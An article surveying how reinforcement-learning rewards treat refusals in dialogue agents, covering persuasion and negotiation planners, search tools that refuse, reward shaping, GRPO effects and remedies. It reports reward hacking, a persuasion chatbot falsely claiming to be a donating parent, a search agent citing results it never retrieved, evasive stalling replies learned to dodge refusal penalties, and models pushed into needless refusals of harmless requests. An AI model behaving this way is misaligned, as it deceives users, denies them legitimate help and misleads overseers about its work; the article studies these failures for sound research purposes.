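When a user rejects a list of suggestions, EAR also uses the rejection as training data. It treats the rejected items as negative examples and immediately retrains the component that ranks items. Recommenders usually learn from what people chose and have little reliable evidence of what people dislike. EAR does not update its policy at this point, although its developers note that a rejection also suggests the recommendation came at the wrong time. *Interactive Path Reasoning on Graph for Conversational Recommendation* (2020), whose policy decides only whether to ask or recommend, leaves adapting to rejected items for future work.

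In tests with simulated users, EAR found the right item within 15 turns in 42.9% of conversations about music artists and 97.1% of those about local businesses. A system that recommended on every turn and learned only from rejections did so in 20.9% and 27.1%. Rejections alone are therefore a slow way to find out what someone wants. Each simulated user had one target item, taken from records of real choices, so a rejection always meant that the target was missing from the list. Real customers also decline because of the price, or because they have changed their mind about buying.

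### Turning a "no" into a number

In a negotiation, the other party has interests of its own. PPDPP, the method in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2023), trains a small model to choose a buyer's strategy on each turn, such as proposing a counter-price. ChatGPT puts the strategy into words, a second copy of ChatGPT plays the seller, and a third judges the outcome:

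1. After each exchange, the judge answers ten times whether the two sides have reached a deal. "No deal" counts as −1 and "deal" as +1, and the negotiation succeeds only if the average is 1.
2. If there is a deal, the reward is the buyer's share of the gap between the two target prices. For a kettle that the seller lists at $40 and the buyer wants for $20, a deal at $30 earns 0.5.
3. If there is no deal after eight turns, the reward is the judge's average, which is −1 if all ten answers are "no deal".
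4. Every earlier turn costs 0.1.

After learning from human negotiations but before reinforcement learning, the planner reached a deal in 66.5% of cases, with an average buyer's share of 0.228, counting failed negotiations as 0. Reinforcement learning raised the share to 0.338 but lowered the deal rate to 61.2%. Among completed deals, the buyer's share therefore rose from about 0.34 to 0.55. The drop of ten deals out of 188 negotiations could be chance, but the researchers expected a drop because a buyer who demands more gives the seller less reason to agree.

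If each failure counts as −1 and the penalty for turns is ignored, the average reward rose from about −0.11 to −0.05, because the better prices outweighed the additional refusals.

*Strength Lies in Differences!* (2024) uses a similar reward for charity appeals, giving 1 for a donation, −1 for failure and −0.1 per turn. Its method, TRIP, trains a planner against 40 simulated users with different personalities and instructions for resisting persuasion. TRIP obtained a donation in 55.3% of test conversations, compared with 32.3% for PPDPP and 9.3% for ChatGPT without a planner. When trained against only one simulated user, TRIP succeeded in 44.0%, so about half of its lead over PPDPP came from training against users who refuse in different ways.

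A designer can also leave out the penalty for refusals. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) uses the amount donated, up to $2, as the reward, so a refusal gets zero. *ToMAP* (2025) rewards the change in the other party's agreement after each turn, so a persuader can get a positive reward even if the other party still disagrees at the end.

If every conversation ends in a yes or a no, GRPO computes the same advantages whether a refusal gets a reward of 0 or −1. The size of the penalty starts to matter when there is a third outcome.

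In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the main reward is 3 if the simulated person accepts, 1 for a conditional acceptance, −1 if the person remains undecided and −3 for a rejection. Suppose pressing an undecided person for a decision leads to acceptance with probability $a$ and otherwise to rejection. Pressing then raises the expected reward if $3a - 3(1-a) > -1$, which means $a > 1/3$. In practice the risk is even smaller, because only the third rejection ends the conversation.

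The PROBE-RPO method adds a reward for each turn. The trainer asks the model playing the other person three yes-or-no questions, including whether it has become more open to the proposal. The trainer asks these questions in a separate copy of the conversation that the persuader never sees. The persuader gets a reward if "yes" has become more likely since the previous turn, and this reward also counts for earlier turns.

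A model with 4 billion parameters trained with these turn rewards won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. The best version trained without them reached 35.8%, and the best untrained model reached 25.8%. But every system was rejected outright in only 5 to 13 of the 120 conversations. The systems differed mainly in how many people stayed undecided, so the experiment gives little evidence about learning from refusals.

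### When a "no" should stand

A well-informed refusal can be a good outcome of a charity appeal because the money belongs to the donor, whereas a customer who rejects a lid that doesn't fit still shares the seller's goal of finding one that does. *Persuasion for Good* (2019), the dataset behind much of this research, includes declining to donate among its labels for what a person may do, but the planners' rewards treat it as a failure. *Refine and Imitate* (2020) faults one of its models because it "didn't try hard to persuade" after a user had rejected the donation.

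PPDPP and TRIP cannot learn to accept a refusal. Their conversations continue until the planner succeeds or the turns run out, so the planner has no action for stopping politely after a "no".

In one of TRIP's published conversations, a simulated user says, "I have my own children to support." The paper classifies this as a resisting strategy called self-pity. The planner responds with a personal story, in which the chatbot begins "As a parent myself" and says it has given $100. The chatbot is a language model, so it has no children, and it had given nothing. The paper presents the reply as well tailored. The reward could not penalize the false claims because it depends only on the donation and the number of turns.

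In another conversation, a user doubts the charity and asks what percentage of the money reaches the children. The chatbot replies that the charity is highly reputable and more than a hundred years old. The user is reluctant partly because they don't know the percentage, so the chatbot should give the true figure, even if the user then firmly refuses.

A dialogue system can plan for a "yes" without seeming pushy. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) describes a system that needs no training. It simulates possible continuations of a conversation and estimates how likely the simulated user would be to donate after each. People who talked to it rated it less manipulative than plain ChatGPT, at 2.29 against 2.96 on a five-point scale, and also more convincing. Such ratings are useful for detecting pressure, but they don't capture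 lies that people haven't noticed.

People can also refuse late, by agreeing and then backing out. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) penalize the persuader when this happens. The penalty has a weight of 0.2, while agreement and donation size each have a weight of 0.4. A policy can reduce the penalty by not extracting hasty promises, or by making it awkward to back out. Zeng and colleagues report fewer changes of mind and slightly higher donations. However, these results come from models that predict the rewards, and the predictor for changes of mind explained only about 6% of the variation in real conversations.

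Liu and colleagues' simulator already contains most of what a better reward would need. Before the simulated person decides, the simulator checks whether the proposal conflicts with the person's values, and only then whether any concerns remain. The trainer could therefore distinguish these two reasons for refusal, but both score −3. A designer could stop penalizing refusals based on values and reward the persuader for ending the conversation at that point. The designer could also add a question about whether the person feels pressured, which none of the three existing questions covers. The simulated people already become more resistant under pressure, which offers some protection.

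The reward should distinguish between a customer who rejects one option and a customer who declines the offer altogether. If a customer tells a shop's assistant model "that one doesn't fit", the model should look for another lid. It should stop offering lids if the customer has understood the offer and says "I don't want a new lid". Using a single penalty for both refusals would push the model to argue with the second customer.

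### Tools that refuse

A tool's refusal matters only as information, because a tool has no wishes to respect. The reward can count passing that information on to the user as success. In *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, the simulated bus service earned its full reward of 20 even when it told the user that no bus matched the request.

Most search tools always return the closest passages they have, even if none is relevant. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested what happens when a tool refuses instead. They took 557 questions, removed the articles containing the answers from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and gave the questions to existing models without further training. The table shows how often three of these models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, abstained on average.

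| What the tool returned | Abstentions (%) |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 24.4 |
| Irrelevant passages with a low-confidence warning | 29.2 |
| An empty list | 79.4 |
| A code meaning "no result" | 79.5 |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7 |
| The same, with advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5 |

With the explanation, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5% on average. The models varied widely. Qwen3-32B abstained almost every time, while Haiku 4.5 abstained on only 34.2% of the questions in one of the two sets.

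Search-R1, a model trained to search with a reward for exact answers only, abstained less than 1% of the time. It searched more often after a refusal and then answered anyway. In 72% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, its reasoning mentioned a finding that no search had returned. The abstention threshold predicts this behavior when "unknown" receives no reward.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also mostly ignored the refusal, and their abstention rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. They answered from memory and were right on 39% of the questions and wrong on about 43%. The refusal meant only that the index lacked the answer, so whether answering was a mistake depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence had more effect, raising their abstention rate to 17.3%.

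These models were not trained on the tool's refusals, so the study shows how existing models react to a refusal, but not what a reward based on refusals would teach them. Search-R1's behavior fits its reward, but could also be due to its underlying model, its prompt or the number of passages it receives, all of which differ from those of the Qwen3 models. A direct test would train two copies of one model with a tool that sometimes refuses, and reward only one of them for answering "unknown". Penalizing the policy for each refusal by the tool would be a poor substitute, since the policy could avoid the penalty by not searching.

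Such training would also need a tool that refuses accurately. In the main experiment, Chandradevan and colleagues gave the tool labels showing which questions had no answer in the index. When a strict judge model made that decision instead, the tool refused on 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions in the two sets, but also on 28% and 36% of the answerable ones. A policy trained to accept that tool's refusals would learn to give up on many questions that the index could answer.

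## Whether models learn the goal or learn to avoid refusals

A policy can reduce its refusal penalties by solving more tasks without refusing, or by no longer saying "no" when it should. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a broken kettle and asks the shop's assistant to skip the identity check, which is there to stop thieves from collecting other people's refunds. The assistant can take two paths:

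- **Path A:** It declines to skip the check and explains how to complete it. 60% of customers then complete the check and get their refund.
- **Path B:** It never says no. It writes "I'm looking into your options" and leaves it at that. 20% of customers find the check by themselves and get their refund.

A refund after a completed check earns 1, and each refusal subtracts $p$. Path A earns $0.6 - p$ on average and path B earns 0.2, so path B earns more when $p$ exceeds 0.4. With a penalty of 0.5, moving from A to B doubles the average reward from 0.1 to 0.2, but the share of customers who get their refund falls from 60% to 20%. Refusals also fall to zero, so a trainer who watches only the reward and the refusal rate would see both improve.

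The threshold depends on the task. If the customer asks twice and the assistant declines twice, it drops to 0.2. In general, the path with more refusals is better only if

$$\Delta S > p \, \Delta N,$$

where $\Delta S$ is its lead in success rate and $\Delta N$ is the number of extra refusals. The same penalty can therefore be harmless on one task and harmful on another. Making the penalty local doesn't help, because the refusal itself still pays it. Qwen3Guard's hybrid reward has a similar weakness, since it caps the score of every open refusal.

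### Penalties that leave the best policy unchanged

Even without a penalty, the refund reward favors path A. Designers add intermediate rewards and penalties because models learn slowly when the only reward comes at the end of a long conversation. This practice, called reward shaping, can easily change which policy is best.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. If each step in the right direction earns 3 extra points, a step forward and a step back earn a net 1 point, so the bicycle can keep gaining points by riding around forever. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this in 1998, when their simulated bicycle circled its starting point.

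The solution is to take the extra points back when the bicycle turns around. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In a conversation, the state is everything written so far. Over the rest of the conversation, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential at the end is zero, the shaping rewards from turn $t$ onwards add up to

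$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} F(s_k, s_{k+1}) = -\Phi(s_t).$$

Potential-based shaping changes the expected return of every possible next reply by the same amount, which depends only on the current state of the conversation, so the best reply stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of shaping reward can make a worse policy optimal, and that the designer can rule this out only by knowing more about the task.

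A flat refusal penalty does not have this form. Paths A and B start from the same message and both end in a closed conversation, so under this form their shaping rewards would have the same total. With a flat penalty, the totals are $-p$ and 0.

In a potential-based version, $\Phi$ is $-p$ while the latest reply is a refusal and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the assistant loses $p$ when it declines to skip the check and gets $p$ back when it explains how to complete the check, so Path A again earns 0.6 however large $p$ is. If the customer leaves straight after the refusal, the assistant must also get $p$ back when the conversation ends. A designer who wants to penalize such an ending beyond the lost refund is changing the goal, which shaping cannot do safely.

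A more useful potential would estimate the chance of eventual success. Klassen notes that learning becomes easy if the potential equals the best achievable return. In the kettle example, the potential would be 0.6 after the refusal on path A and 0.2 after the vague reply, so the trainer would immediately reward the refusal more.

The guarantee assumes that rewards propagate to earlier turns. If the goal reward propagates but the shaping reward is local, the refusal receives the penalty and a later turn receives the offsetting reward. The refusal's credit is then $0.6 - p$, and the threshold of 0.4 applies again. *CIGPO* (2026) uses a local shaping reward of this kind for models that read evidence over several turns. It rewards each turn for the increase in the log-probability of the correct answer, which is a difference between two states, but does not propagate these rewards to earlier turns.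 With an undiscounted trajectory-level score, the penalty and the offsetting reward cancel, so the shaping has no effect.

Most rewards in use are not potential-based. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which trajectories a policy tends to produce. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) gives the same warning about general step-by-step rewards that language models design.

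### Small penalties under GRPO

GRPO can make even a tiny penalty outweigh a higher success rate. Suppose the identity check is so hard that path A succeeds 6% of the time and path B 2%. With a penalty of 0.01, path A still earns more on average, 0.05 compared with 0.02. But in a group with two conversations of each kind, all four fail 85% of the time. Their rewards are −0.01, −0.01, 0 and 0, and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. Averaged over all groups, path A gets an advantage of about −0.8, so training moves the policy to path B. Without the division, path A's average advantage would be +0.015.

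Wang (2026) observed such an effect in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Agents doing simulated household tasks received a small extra reward, in the form of a potential difference, for predicting their next observation. Under standard GRPO, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. Reducing the weight of the extra reward from 0.1 to 0.01 made no difference. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of agents without the extra reward.

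The theorem did not strictly cover this reward, because the reward's potential depended on the policy's own predictions. But the weight still cancels by simple algebra, and the same is true for refusal penalties. The danger is greatest early in training and on hard tasks, where whole groups fail.

### When the reward favors refusing

No published experiment appears to test the two-path problem directly, but a controlled study with the opposite incentive comes close. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to either answer a question about an image or refuse. Their outcome-only reward scores the choice between answering and refusing. Their answer-aware reward changes these scores, halves their weight, and gives up to 3 extra points for using the words of a reference answer. Both rewards also include small terms for length and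 repetition.

| Type of question | Outcome-only: refuse / answer | Answer-aware, before halving: refuse / answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 / −3.0 | +2.0 / −2.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 / +1.5 | −1.5 / +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 / +0.5 | −0.2 / +0.5 |

On ambiguous questions, the outcome-only reward gives 1.5 points more for refusing, whatever the image shows. Yet the reference replies to these questions are answers with a brief safety note.

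A larger model judged the trained models' replies. It counted replies as reward hacking if, for example, they refused needlessly, used a stock refusal or ignored the image. The table shows the percentage of such replies by model size, in billions of parameters. The evidence-aware reward adds points when a reply mentions things visible in the image, which a program checks by matching keywords.

| Reward and questions | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
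|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only, clear questions | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware, clear questions | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware, clear questions | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| Answer-aware, ambiguous questions added | 30.6 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 15.8 |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but with the outcome-only reward, the judge still rated 54.9% of the 32B model's replies as worse than those from before reinforcement learning. The answer-aware reward reduced this to 26.4%.

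The new score for refusing ambiguous questions cannot explain the improvement on clear questions, because that training set contained no ambiguous ones. The two rewards also balance risky and harmless questions in nearly the same way. Without the word-matching term, refusing earns a higher expected reward than answering once the chance that a question is risky exceeds 33% under the outcome-only reward and 36% under the answer-aware one. The improvement therefore probably came from the reference answers. A needless refusal shares few words with a real answer, so the word-matching term, though a crude measure of content, lowered the reward for refusing needlessly.

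With the outcome-only reward, adding ambiguous questions to the training and test sets raised the hacking rate by 5.5 points to 48.1% for the 2B model and by 6.1 points to 39.3% for the 4B model. With the answer-aware reward, the increases were 5.1 and 3.3 points, so correcting the score for ambiguous questions removed little of the increase for the 2B model. Some of the increase may also reflect harder test questions, since the test set changed too.

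Yao and colleagues introduce a measure for failures that training newly rewards:

$$\text{NRFR} = P\big(\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{RL}}) > r(y_{\text{SFT}})\big)$$

Here $y_{\text{RL}}$ is the reply after reinforcement learning and $y_{\text{SFT}}$ is the reply before it. NRFR is the hacking rate among replies whose training reward went up. It was higher than the overall hacking rate for the 2B and 32B models under both the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards, so failures were overrepresented among the apparent improvements.

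The researchers conclude that training creates failures, but their formula does not account for whether the earlier reply was any better. One stock refusal could replace another, score slightly higher for its length, and still count as a created failure. Restricting the measure to cases where the earlier reply was good would support the conclusion more directly.

In an extreme test, one exact refusal phrase earned 5 points and most other replies lost 1. After GRPO training, 48% to 53% of replies were reward hacking, compared with 67% to 68% after training with RLOO, which compares each reply with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO's division magnifies tiny penalties but also shrinks very large rewards. In a group of four where one reply uses the phrase and the other three each lose 1 point, the refusal gets an advantage of +1.73 under GRPO and +6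 under RLOO.

All these experiments are single-turn, and most of their incentives favor refusing. They show that a policy will follow a badly set refusal incentive at the expense of the task, but they don't show how often a penalty for refusing would make it evasive in conversation.

### A warning for every message

A policy can also learn to trigger refusals in another model. In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a small model to write a short safety note that goes in front of the user's message. A larger model, whose weights stay fixed, then reads both. With only harmful requests in training, the small model can earn the full reward by always telling the larger one to refuse.

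The researchers show the result with one example, a grade-school word problem about children following an ice cream truck. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct solved the problem when it had no note. When the small model added a note claiming that the problem was an attempt to get around safety filters, Llama refused to answer. A single example doesn't show how common such refusals were.

Their remedy is to include harmless problems in training. A correct answer to one of these earns 0.8 plus up to 0.2 for brevity, and a wrong answer or a refusal earns nothing. A note that always calls for a refusal now fails on every harmless problem. The brevity bonus keeps the rewards in a group from all being equal, since the larger model usually solves these problems. But when every answer in a group is correct, brevity alone determines the advantages, and GRPO magnifies these small differences in reward too.

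### Policies that find new exploits

Training on whole conversations does not stop a policy from exploiting its reward, as the multi-turn runs in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* showed. In these runs, a counseling model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. A reward model scored each reply given the earlier ones, and the average score determined a single advantage for the whole conversation. The reward model could therefore have detected repetition across replies, but the policy still learned to exploit it much as it did in single-turn training.

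The exploits were mostly habits of style. In the single-turn runs, about 60% of replies eventually began with "Okay". The researchers' method, Dynalize, adds penalties as such habits appear:

1. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for flaws in the replies that training is reinforcing.
2. It describes a flaw precisely enough for a judge to recognize it in a single reply, and adds it to a list of penalties.
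3. The judge checks every new reply against the list, and each flaw it finds costs 0.5.
4. A penalty leaves the list once no sampled reply triggers it.

In multi-turn training, the reward penalizes each flaw only once per conversation, however many replies contain it. The policy then has no incentive to avoid repeating a flaw after the first time. The same problem arises when a conversation receives a single penalty for containing any refusal.

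Quality on MindEval, a separate test scored from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 in single-turn training without the penalties and then fell to 3.37. With the penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The penalties also kept quality from declining in multi-turn training. The researchers then tried to repair the reward model by retraining it with about 15,000 additional comparisons that targeted the known exploits, but the policy learned mostly different exploits.

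A refusal penalty targets only one fixed behavior. If the kettle assistant replaces refusals with "your request is with Finance", somebody has to notice and add a new penalty. Dynalize might detect a phrase that appears in many replies, but its judge has access only to the conversation, not the shop's records, so it could not check whether Finance has the request.

The penalties on the list also may not suit every setting. One found for counseling targets replies that offer a choice between two options, but a customer deciding between a repair and a replacement would find such a reply useful.

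### Telling the two apart

Four tests can help a trainer find out which of the two a policy has learned.

| Test | The policy serves the goal | The policy avoids refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Judge success separately | Success rises with the reward | The reward rises, but success stalls or falls |
| Train a copy without the penalty | The copy does no better | The copy refuses more and succeeds more |
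| Use matched cases where refusing is right | Refusals fall only where answering is right | Refusals fall in both cases |
| Plot success against the refusal rate | Success rises as refusals fall | Success and refusals fall together |

The measure of success should be separate from the training reward. In another experiment by Yao and colleagues, a model answered questions about charts and earned reward only for the format of its answers. Its reward grew to 4.7 times the starting value, but its accuracy grew to only 1.1 times. Using several judges also helps. The MindEval judge in the counseling experiment was the same model that proposed the penalties, so the researchers had two other models rate the same conversations, and both sets of ratings also showed the improvement. In the kettle example, the best measure is the shop's own record of completed checks and refunds.

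Training without the penalty should start from the original model. Removing the penalty at the end of a run may change nothing, because a policy that always takes path B no longer produces path A conversations to reinforce. Wang found that none of the interventions tried after a collapse restored performance. A variant that takes less compute is to write the refusal into the conversation and let the trained policy continue from there. If refunds rise from 20% to 60%, the policy can still follow path A but has learned to avoid it because of the penalty.

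Matched cases should differ in a single fact. For example, one customer might ask the assistant to skip the identity check, and another to skip an optional satisfaction survey. These cases should not resemble the training data too closely, because a policy can learn exactly where a reward applies. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded answering one class of harmful requests, while refusing plain requests still earned the reward. The rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% on the first class but barely rose on the plain requests.

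Plotting success against the refusal rate at several points in training shows whether success rises or falls as the refusal rate changes. In the two-path example, success falls from 60% to 20% as the refusal rate falls from 100% to zero. A plot of all tasks together can hide such a drop. Suppose training raises successes from 50 to 70 on 90 ordinary requests but lowers them from 6 to 2 on 10 requests to skip the check. Total successes still rise from 56 to 72, so the trainer needs a separate plot for the requests where refusing is right.

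### Comparing the remedies

One remedy is to base the reward or penalty for refusing on what refusing achieves. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for models that search for answers. The basic reward for abstaining on a question is 1 minus the model's estimated chance of answering it correctly, so the reward is small on easy questions. The method also adjusts the reward when the share of abstentions in a batch is far above or below the share these estimates imply, which is 30% if the estimates average 0.7. *TIAR* likewise bases the reward for abstaining on the success of the model's attempts.

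For refusals in conversation, a trainer could compare attempts at the same task and penalize refusing only by the success it costs:

$$p = \max(0,\; S_{\text{without refusal}} - S_{\text{with refusal}})$$

In the kettle example, refusing raises success from 20% to 60%, so the penalty is zero. A refusal that lowered success from 60% to 10% would receive a penalty of 0.5. This penalty applies only to the path that is already worse, so it cannot make path B look better than path A if the success rates are accurate. With four attempts on each path, the estimates would rank path B above path A about 5% of the time. The approach also needs a reliable measure of success and enough attempts with and without a refusal, but a policy that never refuses produces no attempts with one.

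Balanced data is easier to arrange. Kim and Kumar also mix harmful and harmless prompts to keep the policy from refusing everything. But the right balance is hard to predict. In RLAAR, the model abstained too much when the share of unsolvable conversations was only somewhat too large. Balancing whole conversations may not be enough either, since ShallowDefend's policy moved towards complying with everything when all turns shared the reward. Balance also cannot correct a wrong incentive. If the penalty is 0.5, path B gets a higher reward than path A on every request to skip the check, no matter how many other requests the training data contains.

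A constraint replaces the fixed penalty with a target. Safe RLHF, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it, maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average harm $c$ below a limit $\tau$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le \tau$$

The objective here omits a term that keeps the policy close to the original model. To apply it to refusals, the designer sets $c$ to 1 for a conversation with a refusal and 0 otherwise. During training, the trainer raises the penalty while the policy refuses too often and lowers it once the policy meets the limit. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots, gives the main argument for adjusting the penalty, which is that a fixed weight makes the outcome depend heavily on a number chosen by hand and can still let a high reward outweigh a violation of the limit.

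But a constraint on the wrong quantity causes the same problem as a flat penalty. Suppose the shop allows refusals in at most 30% of the conversations about the identity check. The best policy within that limit takes path A 30% of the time and path B 70%, so only 32% of customers get their refund. The automatic penalty settles at 0.4, where both paths earn the same.

The constraint should therefore count only needless refusals. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses such a constraint when it adjusts steering vectors, which change a model's behavior by altering its internal activity. The adjusted vector must not make the model refuse more harmless prompts than it does without any vector. The designer doesn't have to choose the size of a penalty, but still needs labels for harmless requests and so must decide which refusals are wrong, just as with a penalty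 for needless refusals.

Constraints also require a change to GRPO. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding the reward and the penalty together before dividing by the standard deviation distorts their relative weights. Its method standardizes each one separately before combining them. In the difficult version of the identity check, a refusal weight of 0.01 would then give path A an average advantage of about +0.04 instead of −0.8. In a group where every conversation fails, the refusals still get a negative advantage, but only −0.01.

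Girgis and colleagues tested their method on a grid game, simulated driving and mathematics. The method kept to the limits better than the alternatives without reducing task performance. They did not test it on refusals. Limiting the average refusal rate has another weakness, because an assistant could refuse most harmless questions about cleaning products and still meet the limit if it rarely refused anything else.
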